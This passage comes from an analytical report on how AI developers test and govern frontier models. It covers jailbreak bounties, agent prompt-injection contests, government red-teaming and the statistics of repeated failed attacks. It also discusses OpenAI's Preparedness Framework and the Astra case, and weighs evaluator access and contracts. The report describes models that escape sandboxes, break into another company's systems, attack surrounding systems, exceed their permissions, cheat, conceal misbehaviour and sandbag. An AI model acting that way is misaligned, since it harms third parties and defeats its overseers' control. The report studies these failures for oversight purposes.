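| Old system, with separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Production version, whose first check reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an average of 27 hours finding each of the four complete breaks of the old system, and 100 hours finding the one complete break of its first replacement. The production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a complete break and refused only 0.05% of ordinary queries.

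Bounty participants made 569,000 queries to the third system without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers don't name those experts. UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, all attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

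Anthropic also changed the bounty between rounds. It gave participants practice questions with the marking criteria, replaced half of the target questions, and shifted reward money from narrow attacks to those that got more questions answered. The later systems therefore faced somewhat better-prepared attackers, which makes their results more impressive but harder to compare with earlier ones.

### What a run of failures proves

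Suppose that *n* independent attempts to break a safeguard all fail, and that each had the same probability *p* of succeeding. The probability of this outcome is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

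After 60 failures, the success rate could therefore still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. That rate is dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat, because an attacker who made another 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 failures in a row.

Attempts are rarely independent, so the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If six people each try one idea ten times and always fail, their 60 attempts provide little more evidence than six independent ones. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for such a small number, but by exact calculation, six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

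Counting people is a safer way to estimate how often attacks succeed than counting messages, because most messages are steps towards an attack rather than complete attempts. Anthropic's first bounty drew hundreds of thousands of messages, perhaps more, from about 183 active participants. None of them produced a complete break, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of participants who would succeed. If 1,000 similar people attacked the same system, as many as 16 might succeed, and one of them could share the method with everybody else.

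Small numbers of successes are hard to compare as well. The production version of Anthropic's classifiers had about a quarter as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as the old system, but that is a comparison between one discovery and thirteen. If the two systems were equally easy to break, luck would produce a split at least as favourable to the new one about 15% of the time. Pooling all three replacements gives eight discoveries in 993,000 queries, and luck would explain that less than 5% of the time. The new designs probably are better than the old one, then, but there is too little evidence to rank them against each other. (Both calculations generously treat queries as independent.)

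### Why paid volunteers are not a random sample

The 3/*n* rule only covers future attackers who resemble the test's participants. Bounty participants differ from real attackers. Anthropic selected them partly for their ethical judgement, and they had a few weeks or months to work, while an intelligence agency could assign a team for years.

Money affects how hard people try and when they stop. Anthropic paid participants once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Someone with a reliable universal jailbreak might also think it worth more than $50,000, or prefer to keep using it.

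Volunteers also have advantages over ordinary criminals. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to them and told them which answers had passed. Someone without scientific training who was trying to make a weapon would struggle to tell a correct answer from a confidently stated mistake. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweigh the volunteers' lack of time and motivation, so the upper bound from a bounty could be too high or too low for the attackers who matter.

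A developer can reduce the problem by recruiting several groups, such as academics, professional red-teamers, government experts and the public. It can also report each group's results separately, so that a strong group's one success isn't obscured by the many failures of a weaker group. Pooled results would make Anthropic's third system look much safer than it did to the experts who broke it.

### A public contest on AI agents

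Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a contest on attacking AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and some of the models had not yet been released.

Participants worked in simulated environments and tried to make the agents break their own rules, for instance by leaking confidential data or taking forbidden actions. Automated judges ruled quickly, and if a participant appealed, experts from UK AISI or its American counterpart could review the decision.

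About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and the success rate averaged 12.7% per user session. Measured by target behaviour, the rate was 100%, because participants repeatedly broke every model on every behaviour they tested. All three figures are correct, so a developer could quote the first to reassure its customers while a critic could quote the last.

Attacks through material the agent read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the conversation itself.

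The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a private test and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most agents broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on others too, so developers can't assume that their safeguards will fail independently of a competitor's.

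Most of these failures, such as leaking a patient's records, fell far short of severe harm. The contest matters to a preparedness framework mainly because an attacker who took over an agent with High cyber abilities could use those abilities.

Later contests improved on parts of the design. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers tested 13 models and gave each participant a different set of random names for them. The default model was also effectively random. This stopped participants from concentrating on whichever company they thought was weakest, although they were still volunteers.

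Contests of this kind have since become regular. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also helping to fund a three-week public bounty on the agent software that companies deploy. Repeated contests could show whether safeguards are improving if the organisers keep some targets the same.

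### Experts with inside access

Government teams are much smaller than these crowds, but developers give them far more information. In May 2025 UK AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks that could get past the biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

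The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the system, OpenAI strengthened it, and then UK AISI attacked it again. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in its products and policy enforcement, and trained some classifiers further. It also corrected settings that had let dangerous material pass in or out without triggering moderation.

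According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, its experts needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and they triggered many warnings while developing them. If account bans had been switched on, OpenAI would probably have caught an ordinary attacker before the attack succeeded.

CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the two security flaws behind its attack on the agent. OpenAI fixed this problem more quickly, within one business day of the report.

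In 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious query that OpenAI had given them, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the version it then gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

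OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the team that had found the universal jailbreak could confirm that it was fixed. OpenAI had other evidence from separate campaigns that outside red-teamers had run against the cyber safeguards. The final version blocked every high-severity jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. This is a sensible check on the repairs, but it covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

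OpenAI later used this case as an example of good testing. UK AISI had used Codex to build a custom harness for the attack, and OpenAI argued that testers who relied on simpler prompting might have underestimated both the chance of success and the damage. It added that too large a testing budget can exaggerate a risk, so testers should state which attacker they have in mind and how much effort they allowed. By that standard, OpenAI's biology bounties support a rather narrow claim, because the top reward requires a single prompt in a clean chat.

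Safeguards can also be too strict. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked a panel of advisers, the Cyber Frontier Risk Council, where its protections might hinder legitimate security work. The advisers wanted ordinary users to keep access to many kinds of authorised research on software flaws, but thought some advanced work should be open only to verified defenders. OpenAI said it was using their advice to decide what belongs in its restricted-access programme.

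Four private red-teaming organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before releasing the models in July.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found barely affected the model's ability. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks before repairs and on none afterwards. That result is little evidence of how well the safeguards would stop attacks the search didn't find.

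UK AISI had the same kind of inside access as the private firms, and in every round of testing before the launch it produced universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards. These often took only hours to develop and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 anyway. It had already accepted that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and its stated aim is to make finding them take considerable time and effort. UK AISI's work took only a few hours, but ordinary attackers could need longer because they can't read the monitor's reasoning and may lose their accounts while they experiment. A test of that aim would give skilled attackers only normal access, keep account bans in place, and record how many hours and accounts they needed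 to find a universal jailbreak.

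## How evidence becomes a decision inside the company

UK AISI showed OpenAI that it could break GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, but had no vote on whether the company released the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, outsiders can supply evidence at several points, and OpenAI's staff, executives and directors decide what to do about it.

### From the reports to the chief executive

The Safety Advisory Group receives the evidence in two reports. One, the Capabilities Report, contains the automated test scores and anything that should affect how the group interprets them. OpenAI describes the decision on a threshold as a "holistic judgment", so the group can consider how sound the tests were. An outside evaluator who shows that a test underestimates the model could persuade the group to disregard a reassuring score. The group could also use this discretion to explain away a worrying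 score.

The Safeguards Report covers how well each planned safeguard works, how much risk would remain and any notable gaps in the information. An appendix to the framework gives examples of suitable evidence. For resistance to jailbreaks, these include the results of public bounties, the results of expert red-teaming and the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. Bounty results can therefore inform the decision, but OpenAI doesn't specify what result would count as a pass.

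A bad bounty result doesn't necessarily stop a release. For each known way malicious users could cause severe harm, OpenAI has to establish at least one of three claims: users can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable damage, or only trustworthy people have access. If red-teamers disprove the first claim, OpenAI can rely on the second. That is sensible if the monitoring works, but an outsider who has tested only one of these safeguards can't refute the whole case for release.

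| Step | Who acts | How outside evidence can enter | What OpenAI must do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Staff prepare it; the Safety Advisory Group reviews it | Third-party evaluation or expert red-teaming, if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it | No stated duty to reply |
| Safeguards Report | Staff prepare it; the Safety Advisory Group reviews it | Bounty results and outside attacks on the safeguards | No stated duty to reply before release |
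| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | An independent expert's opinion, if the group asks for one | Include it in the analysis that the group reads |
| Decision | The chief executive or a delegate | Through the group's recommendation | No stated duty to reply |
| Oversight | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | No route described | No stated duty to reply |

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a duty to respond to outsiders is a commitment about safeguards already in use. If it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are still good enough. A jailbreak found by an outsider could count as such evidence, but OpenAI decides what is reasonable.

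The Safety Advisory Group is less independent than its name suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair to renewable one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision for the group. The group tries to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. Leadership can reject a recommendation or decide without the group, and the framework states that the group can't "filibuster".

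OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. The framework gives outside evaluators no such right, so they may never find out whether the group took their work seriously.

OpenAI's November 2026 description of its process was a little firmer about outside testing. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company has third parties test its most capable models before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions made at each stage from research to release, and the board's committee oversees them. The description strengthens the expectation that a test will take place, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the result.

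### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 it became unclear how OpenAI had organised the work of running tests and writing reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

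OpenAI denied this the next day. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

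The two accounts are closer than they first appear. By Constantin's reading, nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for the separate risks, but there is disagreement about whether those people still form a team. Her main worry in the article was that no single team would see all the risks together, and OpenAI's answer is to put one executive, rather than a team, in charge of that.

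Neither account settles whether the reports have got worse. Version 2 of the framework doesn't give a Preparedness team any named role in the decision, so OpenAI could disband the team without breaking its own rules. The practical danger is that a specialist in one subject misses what a finding means for another. For example, a cyber specialist might treat a model's attempt to escape its sandbox only as a hacking result, when it is also evidence about misalignment.

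### What the board's committee can do

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework let the Safety and Security Committee review decisions, but only the full board could reverse them. The committee has since gained formal powers through concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025. One concession lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release. Another requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security.

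*Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by staff at two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, describes how the committee has used its authority. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its requests for more information before a final review had also caused a delay "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back.

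Those two cases are the best public evidence that the committee makes a difference, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what prompted them. It is therefore unclear whether an outside tester's finding led to either delay. The testimony came three months before OpenAI's warnings about Astra, so it doesn't cover what the committee did in that case.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had advised readers to assume that OpenAI does "whatever leadership wants", and considered it unlikely that the Safety Advisory Group, the committee or the board would object successfully. Kolter's testimony counts against the strongest form of that prediction, but a delay that executives accept without complaint is a fairly weak test of the committee's power. Blocking a finished model for good would be much harder for the committee.

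The committee may also lack the staff to question what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was employed to support their oversight. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the board of the business it oversees. If the committee learns about outside tests from company staff, it will depend on the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

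### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if attackers can simply use another. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its safeguards only if it:

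- judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help making a pathogen, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40. The last condition by itself would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped 41, so any stricter limit would have to come mainly from the first condition. If every attacker whom OpenAI turns away then succeeds with the rival's model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would change little. But if some attackers give up after a failure or don't have access to the rival's model, the total number of successes would rise. OpenAI would have to estimate how attackers behave while it was losing customers to a less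 careful competitor.

The reviewer of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* liked the clause on the whole, because promising to announce the change and share evidence is better than weakening safeguards quietly. They thought the clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its protections are inadequate. They didn't object to the wording, but they didn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival.

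When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. This less noticed provision may matter more than the competitor clause, because a rival's release can make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate in an ordinary decision, which the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in any of its posts about Astra in August and September 2026.

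Outside evaluators could make the clause more credible by testing both companies' models. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's safeguards from public evidence, which is often limited. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders instead proposed common safety standards, so that a company that takes more precautions wouldn't fall behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its own pause in training. The company said it had paused despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal left open how the limits would be enforced.

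### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's process used to resemble OpenAI's. Staff compiled reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model needed stronger protections. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, shifted the emphasis to Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains how its protections address it. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap describes the company's planned safety work.

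The change lets outsiders review a whole Risk Report and challenge the reasoning that leads from test results to the conclusion that a model should be released. An evaluator who only tests the model can report that it solved a set of hacking tasks, but usually can't say whether the company is right to release it. Later versions of the policy keep external review, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

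The same rewrite dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

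That argument has some force, since a pause by one company doesn't prevent a catastrophe caused by another. But a company makes this kind of pledge because it expects to be under pressure later, and an exception for close rivals releases the company when it most wants to break the pledge. Anthropic's exception is also broader than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI's applies only if a rival has released a dangerous model with inferior safeguards, whereas Anthropic's could apply even if a close competitor had excellent safeguards, because Anthropic would still have lost its lead.

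Anthropic slowed down later in the year without the pledge. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay shows that a company can hold back voluntarily, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so again.

Google DeepMind bases its decision on a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. In September 2025 it said it reviews safety cases before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. It also extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. A review just before public release would miss the danger that such a model could affect the company's own work long before any customer used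 it.

### Astra: four weeks from warning to designation

OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 was the first real test of its rules for Critical models. The company had deployed its first model treated as High for cybersecurity only that February. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

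OpenAI acted on the finding immediately, even though it hadn't classified the model. It paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, whereas it had previously required such monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

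On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so it wasn't purely a response to Astra's test results. The largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, while other Astra workloads continued because they already met the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, a research and safety executive, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

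OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later it designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

The evidence for the designation was fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

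The sandbox escape helps explain why OpenAI's classification was more cautious than Irregular's outside findings, since Irregular had tested Astra with the browser's sandbox switched off.

How much outsiders contributed to the designation is unclear. On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, and to recommend security controls so that these groups could run the riskier tests safely. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI didn't name any of them or say whether their results affected the designation. It mentioned "expert-driven assessments" without specifying whether the experts worked for OpenAI.

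The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left the classifiers and account checks with about a fifth as many to catch. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of these tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But the post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't work out how often Astra might still misbehave. OpenAI also declared the safeguards sufficient while a new wave of internal red-teaming was still in progress.

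OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Most users therefore got a model with much less usable hacking ability than the one OpenAI had classified as Critical. This is an example of the framework's "trust-based access" claim, which depends on ordinary users being unable to get round the restrictions.

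### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Version 2 contains an unusually direct instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The table compares this instruction and related passages with what the company did.

| What version 2 required or anticipated | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but the April 2025 text was still in force on 1 September |
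| It halts development until it has specified Critical-standard safeguards | It paused work that fell below its new security requirements and continued other work |
| A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it | OpenAI tightened isolation, access and monitoring from 7 August |
| OpenAI publishes its reasoning and information about safeguards, with redactions where necessary | It published three posts before release and promised more detail in the system card |

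In its defence, OpenAI could argue that it had specified safeguards by the time it knew Astra was Critical. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI didn't conclude until 1 September that Astra had done so. By then it had described the safeguards it thought such a model needed, covering both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself.

OpenAI's control of the date weakens this defence. On 7 August it had enough evidence to say that it couldn't rule out Critical, and under an ordinary reading of a precautionary rule, the halt would start then. Otherwise a company could keep developing a dangerous model for as long as its tests remained inconclusive. OpenAI said it was applying the same principle as in 2025, when it strengthened protections as its models approached High in biology. But version 2 has no instruction to halt development at High, so acting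 early in 2025 had been much less disruptive.

Not For Private Gain made a related criticism. It credited OpenAI with pausing some of Astra's training and evaluation, but objected that the company was improvising safeguards when it needed them instead of applying standards written earlier. The 1 September post describes what Astra's safeguards are meant to prevent, but it doesn't set a general standard that an outsider could use to judge the next Critical model, such as how long a skilled attacker should need to break the safeguards.

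A complete halt would also have set back safety work. OpenAI needed to run Astra to measure its abilities and test its safeguards, and it gave safety and alignment work priority when moving workloads to the more secure environments. The framework doesn't define "further development", so testing and repairs arguably don't count. That argument doesn't cover the large reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the run before designating Astra as Critical and before publishing any revised framework.

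OpenAI seems to have followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording. It slowed down, at considerable cost by its own account, and strengthened its protections before release. But the rule told it to stop, and OpenAI instead judged for itself which work was safe enough to continue, without needing any outsider to agree. The instruction to stop also has little legal force because, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI left it out of its companion framework, the document that exposes the company to penalties under California law.

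### GPT-6.1 Astra

Within weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI dropped plans to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

On 1 September OpenAI had listed the same quality among Astra's strengths, calling Astra its most aligned model to date. The next version's failure shows that good alignment results for one model don't automatically carry over to another, even within the same family.

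The case also shows that OpenAI can stop a release for reasons other than a model's level of dangerous capability. Staying within authorised limits is close to what the framework calls "instruction alignment", one of the claims the company can use to argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Without that claim, OpenAI would have had to rely more on monitoring and restricted permissions, and it chose not to release the model.

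The reported evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, so this isn't a case of an outside challenge stopping a release. Outsiders may be able to contribute earlier next time, because the outside assessments OpenAI announced in November cover its largest reinforcement-learning run and some unreleased models, ITPro reports.

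## Access, contracts and the independence of evaluators

Outside evaluators can assess only what a developer lets them examine and publish only what their contract allows. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to loosen both limits somewhat for four organisations that would work inside the company, but many AI safety researchers thought it had promised more than it had.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sorted the arrangements between developers and evaluators into three levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to do the work, and includes everything in the level before it.

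| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Main security cost | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Put questions to it, read its answers and chain of thought, use helpful-only and earlier versions, switch classifiers on and off | Broad topics in the training data, the standing instructions, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about its own test results | Fairly low, since evaluators see only what the model writes | Obvious dangerous abilities and obvious weaknesses |
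| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain it on their own data, see the probability of each word it might write, see how classifiers label each message | Tool settings and the detailed methods behind its own tests | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and design; leaked attacks could help criminals | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter its internal activity, retrain it towards any goal, test the classifiers separately | Detailed contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act | Evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights | Whether the model hides abilities, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

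With black-box access, evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. It is much harder to show that the ability is absent, because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the probability of that word directly. (Long answers are harder, since a model can phrase the same instructions in countless ways.)

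White-box access is especially useful for catching a model that sandbags, because the model's internal activity may reveal knowledge that its answers omit. Researchers had used white-box methods to look for sandbagging in open models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed model.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong. Giving evaluators more documents doesn't make up for the lost time, since they need time to read them.

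Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access when the decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation. A model close to OpenAI's Critical threshold would qualify, but theft of such a model would also do the most damage. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, logging what evaluators do, or having them work on site. The researchers think that, with these protections, grey-box access is already "clearly within reach" of the frontier companies.

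For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the raw chain of thought and a version of the model with fewer restrictions, which is close to AL1 access. METR saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI told it about similar incidents inside the company. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But a future model that misbehaved much less might be either more trustworthy or better at avoiding detection. METR said that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

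### What OpenAI's contracts require

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. The wording differs between excerpts, but the main terms are these:

- Evaluators keep confidential what OpenAI shows them, the work they produce and the terms of the agreement itself.
- They submit anything they want to publish to OpenAI and wait for its written approval.
- Outputs of unreleased models count as OpenAI's confidential information, and so does any work that evaluators create by using those models.
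- OpenAI offers every evaluator compensation, either as direct payment or by covering some of the cost of using its models. Payment never depends on the results, and some evaluators decline it.

OpenAI applies the term on unreleased models according to a model's status on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish, so it no longer covers outputs from the customer version after launch. But OpenAI doesn't normally release helpful-only versions or early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so results from those stay confidential. These versions often give the best evidence of what a model could do for a determined attacker, so OpenAI keeps control over some of the most alarming results an evaluator could find. One excerpt lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people will be using the model by then.

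However, the same excerpt allows researchers to publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a publicly available version of the model.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to check that the facts are right. It also says sensitive access, such as access to helpful-only models, requires strict security. As evidence that the system allows publication, it points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such reviews.

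METR said in a note attached to its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions about safety alone. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

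A company's right to block a report can affect what evaluators write even if the company never uses it, because evaluators know which sentences might cause trouble and usually want access to the next model. Readers have no way to count the reports that went unpublished. The informal understanding seems to have protected METR's conclusions this time, but it could disappear if OpenAI's management changed or a finding was embarrassing enough.

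OpenAI's security argument is stronger than its accuracy argument. A careless report could reveal a working jailbreak, and METR itself thinks developers can reasonably check that a report doesn't give away sensitive technical details. The accuracy argument doesn't justify a veto, because OpenAI could send corrections and publish its own reply if the evaluator rejected them.

The rule on payment prevents the most blatant conflict of interest, in which a company pays more for a good result. It does less to address an evaluator's wish to be hired again, and even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer for access.

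### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

In July 2026, Apollo Research argued for evaluating models during training as well as after it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo expects scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers don't want) to increase partway through training and then become harder to see, because training might teach the model to hide the behaviour without removing the motive. An evaluator who tests only the final version would miss the period when the evidence is easiest to find.

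Apollo therefore proposed three kinds of access to a training run. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model, examine the data and tasks used to train it, or review how the developer responded to warning signs. The third kind matters because a series of sensible corrections can add up to a bad result. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write this way regardless of how it will act.

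Developers could investigate all this themselves, and to some extent they do. But Apollo argued that internal alignment work is already rushed, and that a company can't publish the data others would need to check its conclusions. Apollo also doubted that developers would value such assessments as help with debugging. Their own engineers are better placed to fix the problems they already know about, so outsiders are most useful on problems the company has little reason to look for.

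According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in independent embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its staff, systems and unreleased models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI followed this on 22 September with four areas for assessment and seven principles for assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before anyone publishes them. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak, which others could copy, but makes less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

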